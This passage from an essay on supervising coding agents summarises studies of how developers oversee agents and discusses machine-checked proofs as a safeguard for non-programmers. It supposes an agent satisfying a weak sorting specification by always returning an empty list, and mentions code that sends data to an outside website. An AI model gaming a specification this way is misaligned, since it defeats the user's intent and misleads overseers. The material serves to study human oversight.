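Checking finished work is only part of supervising an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Before giving an agent a task, the developers wrote standing instructions and listed things it must never delete. They planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, but reviewed the code afterwards.

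Much of this takes knowledge of programming. To divide a job well, a developer has to know how its parts fit together. One developer said that when planning stalls, he writes the crucial piece of code himself and gives it to the agent. Developers also think about security and maintenance unprompted, whereas an agent may overlook them if nobody mentions them. After each correction, the developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else.

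When reviewing code, these developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan or passing tests as proof of good work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some also trusted the agent when they reached the limits of their own knowledge. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge Go code. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is poor protection against a mistake that both are likely to make.

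For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised the agents. The researchers adapted a framework for supervising machines such as autopilots and industrial robots into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating reusable assets.

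They then used these stages to analyse discussions among developers on Reddit. Developers were trying to keep the agent close to what they intended, enforce standards beyond finishing the task, and keep understanding the work. To do this, they put more effort into planning, gave some supervision to other agents, and saved guidance they would otherwise have to repeat.

A goal-setter can plan around a purpose and teach an agent the rules of her own field, but she can't fix code by hand. Reviewing is somewhere in between, since she can judge what a program does more easily than how it does it. Saved guidance may be the most promising for her, because an experienced developer could write security instructions once and hundreds of people who have never programmed could use them. They would be relying on the developer's execution experience, as the builder's client does, and the instructions would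 cover only the dangers the developer had foreseen.

Neither study can show how well a goal-setter would cope, because both recruited people who could do the work. Park and colleagues required at least three years' experience so that participants could judge the agent's output critically.

### Code that comes with a proof

A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues imagined that a team could treat code as a black box, without reading it, if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the designer wanted. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible input.

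CompCert's developers proved their compiler correct with a machine-checked proof, and agents can now attempt such proofs for ordinary programs. The user, or someone helping her, writes a specification in a formal language. The agent writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. A small proof checker then verifies every step of the proof, so the user has to trust the checker and the specification but not the agent.

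Suppose she wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and her specification requires only that the output be in order. Formally, for any two positions i and j in the output,

if i < j, then output[i] ≤ output[j]

An agent could write a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order, so the program satisfies the specification. The proof takes a line or two, and the checker correctly accepts it.

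She can rule this out by adding requirements. If the input is 3, 1, 2, each row of this table keeps the requirements above it:

| Requirement | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It has as many numbers as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it appears in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | None |

Only 1, 2, 3 satisfies all four requirements. The fourth makes the second and third unnecessary, but someone new to specifications might well have stopped at either of those, because each sounds sensible.

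Even the full specification leaves things out. It permits a program that takes a week to sort a thousand numbers, or one that sends the list to an outside website. It also can't establish that she wanted the smallest number first. If she is deciding which customers to chase for money, she may want the largest debts at the top.

Agents have become fairly good at writing the code and proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications. The models produced verified code for 82% of the problems in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs), and 27% in Lean (a proof assistant). Models have improved considerably since, so those rates are probably out of date. The benchmark also starts with a finished specification, and a goal-setter can't leave writing the specification entirely to the agent.

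People seem to be bad at judging formal specifications. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of formal rules for a player in capture the flag and asked whether the rules would keep the player safe and let it complete its task. The participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, were right only 45% of the time on average. They tended to accept specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones. They were also overconfident, particularly those who knew formal methods.

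The participants in Siu, Leahy and Mann's experiment read rules about movement over time, which may be harder to follow than a rule about sorting. But a goal-setter doesn't have to read formulas. An agent could search for strange outputs that a specification allows and ask her about them in ordinary language. Someone who has never seen a formula can still say that an empty list is no use to her, because the question is about her needs, not about logic. This works only if the search finds the cases that matter. Researchers could test it by repeating the experiment with examples in place of formulas.

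### What each measure does for a goal-setter

These measures help a goal-setter mainly with stating goals and noticing faults, and much less with choosing goals:

| Measure | Choosing goals | Stating them | Noticing faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end check | Little help | Makes her decide what counts as a correct result | Works well if she has something independent to compare with |
| Ecological display | Shows what physical limits allow | Little help | Works best for faults that break a known law |
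| List of requirements and assumptions | Little help | Reveals choices she left open | Saved time in a small trial but caught no more errors |
| Machine-checked proof | Little help | Requires precision, but she may misread the specification | Excludes code that violates the specification |

The ecological display is the exception in the column on choosing goals, because the air-traffic diagram shows which courses are possible before the controller picks one. A factory manager with a similar view of her machines could see whether she had capacity for a rush order. Nobody has a comparable diagram for deciding whether to open a second shop, where the limits are other people's tastes and plans.

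A failed attempt is a poor guide to whether a task is possible. Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that sorts any list after reading only half of it. No such program can exist, but she sees only that the agent hasn't produced one. She can't tell whether the task is impossible or just too hard for this agent, so she may keep paying for more attempts. A programmer would immediately recognise that the task is impossible, and an agent might too if she thought to ask.

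These checks are even less able to show whether a goal is worthwhile. A perfect interface could have shown the family that their aquarium passes would save money over four visits, but they would still have had to work out for themselves whether the children would want to go four times.
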